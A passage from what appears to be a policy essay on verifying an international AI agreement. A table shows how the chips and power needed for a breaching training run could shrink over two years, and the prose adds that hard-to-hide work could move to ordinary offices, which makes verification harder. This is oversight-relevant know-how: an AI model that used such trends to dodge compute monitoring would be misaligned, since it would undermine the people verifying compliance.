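| At signing | 100,000 (200 megawatts) | 100,000 (200 megawatts) |
| One year | 32,000 (63 megawatts) | 3,200 (6 megawatts) |
| Two years | 10,000 (20 megawatts) | 100 (0.2 megawatts) |

At the faster rate, work that required a site inspectors could hardly miss in the first year could be done in an ordinary office by the end of the second. This calculation is a warning about the trend, not a forecast, because nobody knows whether gains this fast could last or would work on so few chips. An agreement that slowed research would also slow the improvement in algorithms, so compliance could be verified for longer.

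Negotiators would still have to work quickly. Almost two months passed between the September summit and the Shenzhen meeting, and the public still didn't know what would trigger an alert. At the faster rate, the number of chips needed to break the agreement would have fallen by about two-fifths in that time.
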